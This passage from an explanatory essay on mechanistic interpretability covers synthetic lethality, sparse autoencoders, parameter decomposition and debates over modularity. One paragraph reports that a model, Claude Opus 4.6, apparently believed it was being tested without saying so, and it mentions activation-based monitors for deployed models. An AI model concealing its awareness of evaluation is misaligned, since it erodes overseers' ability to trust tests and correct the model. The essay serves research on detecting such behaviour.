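Geneticists have the same problem. They call two genes synthetic lethal if an organism survives the loss of either one but not both. Hintze and Adami searched for such pairs in one of their evolved artificial metabolisms. They counted any pair where losing both genes reduced fitness but losing either one alone did not, and found 44 among the 142,311 possible pairs of its 534 genes. Removing genes one at a time would have made every gene in those 44 pairs look unnecessary.

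Hintze and Adami then asked whether the two genes in each pair lay within the same module. They removed the nodes that the largest number of shortest paths pass through, which tend to link modules, and recorded how long each pair stayed connected. Synthetic lethal pairs usually stayed connected, which suggests that both genes were in the same module, though part of the reason is that these genes were already close together in the network.

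They also studied rescue pairs, in which doubling one gene's activity at least partly makes up for cutting the other's to a tenth. These pairs became disconnected sooner than random pairs, even though they were closer together on average, so the two genes were probably often in different modules. In a network of yeast proteins, rescue pairs stayed connected longer than random pairs but not as long as synthetic lethal pairs.

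The location of backups matters when taking a system apart. Removing a whole module reveals what a component and its backup do if both are in that module, but understates the module's role if another module can compensate. Hintze and Adami cite earlier work suggesting that interacting genes often lie in alternative pathways, so their result may not hold for every organism. In their artificial metabolisms, nearly all synthetic lethality came from simple redundancy, whereas in yeast it can involve complex, indirect interactions.

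Their experiment is also evidence that pressure for robustness does not always favour modules. Some metabolisms evolved with a steady supply of raw materials. Others evolved with a quarter of the materials missing at any time, and the missing quarter changed periodically. The second group coped better with missing materials but was less modular for most of the experiment. These metabolisms had evolved several ways to make each material out of others, and the extra reactions connected pathways that could otherwise have stayed separate. These links supplied materials that several pathways needed, whereas links between the two unrelated tasks in McCourt and colleagues' networks only spread errors.

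### Splitting activations into features

Ablation looks for a network's pieces among its components. But two functions can share neurons and still have separate directions, so researchers have also tried to find pieces that are not groups of neurons. The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, which Bereska and colleagues used to count features. It describes a layer's activations x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

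Each d is the direction of a possible feature, each f is that feature's strength, which is never negative and usually zero, and b is a constant. A common way to train the autoencoder is to minimise

(reconstruction error)² + k × (sum of the strengths)

where k sets how heavily the second term counts. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each feature and try to name it.

The penalty on strengths can lead the autoencoder to find the wrong pieces. Suppose a network represents "red" as (1, 0) and "triangle" as (0, 1), and uses them separately. A red triangle gives the activations (1, 1). Describing these activations with two features takes a total strength of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single "red triangle" feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71) needs a strength of only 1.41. If red triangles are common in the data, the penalty therefore favors merging two features that the network uses separately.

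Similar problems occur in practice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found features that seemed to detect words starting with a particular letter but missed some of those words, because more specific features responded to them instead. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points. In one large example, only about 30% of the features matched. If the features depend on the starting point, at least some of them probably aren't the network's own parts.

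Autoencoders also leave things out. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced those activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4's predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The list of features omits anything the reconstruction misses, which could include what a safety researcher is looking for.

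Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, call sparse autoencoders a valuable tool, and they were still developing new versions in June 2026.

### Splitting the weights

A list of features describes a network's activations but not the calculations that turn one set of activations into the next. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the method's main limitations. An alternative is to split the weights into simpler parts. The Hopfield memory is an example of what this could look like. Its table of weights is the sum of 20 simpler tables, one for each pattern, even though every pattern uses every neuron.

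Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, search for such tables when nobody knows them in advance. The pieces must add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and the network should need as few as possible for any one input.

The last requirement matters because there are several ways to split the same weights. For example, a layer that copies two numbers could be split into one piece for each number, or into one piece for their sum and one for their difference. Both pairs add up to the same weights. If only one number is above zero at a time, the first split uses one piece per input and the second uses both, so the method selects the first. If the two numbers were always equal, the second split would need only the sum piece. The right way to split the layer therefore depends on the inputs it receives.

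In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey build a test for backups into the training. For each input, the method estimates which pieces the network doesn't need, then weakens them all at once by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. If two pieces can replace each other, removing them one at a time could make both seem unnecessary. Removing both changes the output, so the method can't label both as unnecessary.

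The original method needed a lot of computing power and was sensitive to its settings. The later one reduced these problems. In both papers, the researchers tested small networks whose mechanisms they largely knew already, so they could check the answers. But the results don't show that the pieces of a large language model would be few enough or simple enough for people to understand.

### Which positions depend on modules?

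In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hoped for something like a brain scan for AI and set the goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. He based his optimism on progress in finding features and tracing how they affect one another. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. They also argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if a conjecture they call explanatory optimism is true.

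Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is even more optimistic and thinks researchers can study neurons directly, without first splitting activations into features. Cammarata gives the example of an older image model in which almost no neuron in the last layer made sense. With a better architecture but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata therefore blames the old architecture and weak tools for much of what researchers had attributed to superposition, and reports that most neurons are now understandable even in models with trillions of parameters.

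testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes this work but points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Related work from Cammarata's company, Goodfire, found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a language model increased its error by only 2.9%. An average like this can hide neurons that matter only in rare cases, and self-repair could make others look unimportant.

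Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that large networks are complex systems, like brains or the weather, whose behaviour doesn't reduce to a few simple mechanisms. They recommend starting with patterns across many neurons instead of with small components. Christopher Potts defends the field against such doubts in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). A method he helped develop looks for concepts along rotated directions, so it doesn't require each concept to have its own neurons.

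Two leading teams have since become less ambitious. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced a move from reverse-engineering whole mechanisms to working on specific safety problems where they could measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to break models into understandable components and explain how these work together, but a complete account has proved difficult. Models are also doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes tools for reading their activations more urgent.

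Translating activations into text has gone better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which that model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now bases monitors for deployed models on such tools, but that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

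| Position | What has to be true | Does it depend on modularity? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Researchers can find the important features and how they interact | No, because features can share neurons |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Networks contain explanations that people can understand | No, because an explanation need not match a group of neurons |
| Cammarata | Most neurons have understandable roles | Partly, because neurons need distinct roles but need not form separate groups |
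| Hendrycks and Hiscott | Behaviour doesn't reduce to simple mechanisms | Partly, because strong modules would weaken the argument |
| Lindsey | Activations contain readable information about what a model is doing | No, because a tool can read a whole layer at once |

Reading a whole layer avoids the search for parts but not the problem of self-repair. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reward descriptions for helping to rebuild the activation, not for being true, so researchers have to check their truth in other ways. One check is to remove the information a description mentions and see whether the model's behavior changes. If it doesn't, the description may be wrong, or the model may have made up for the loss.
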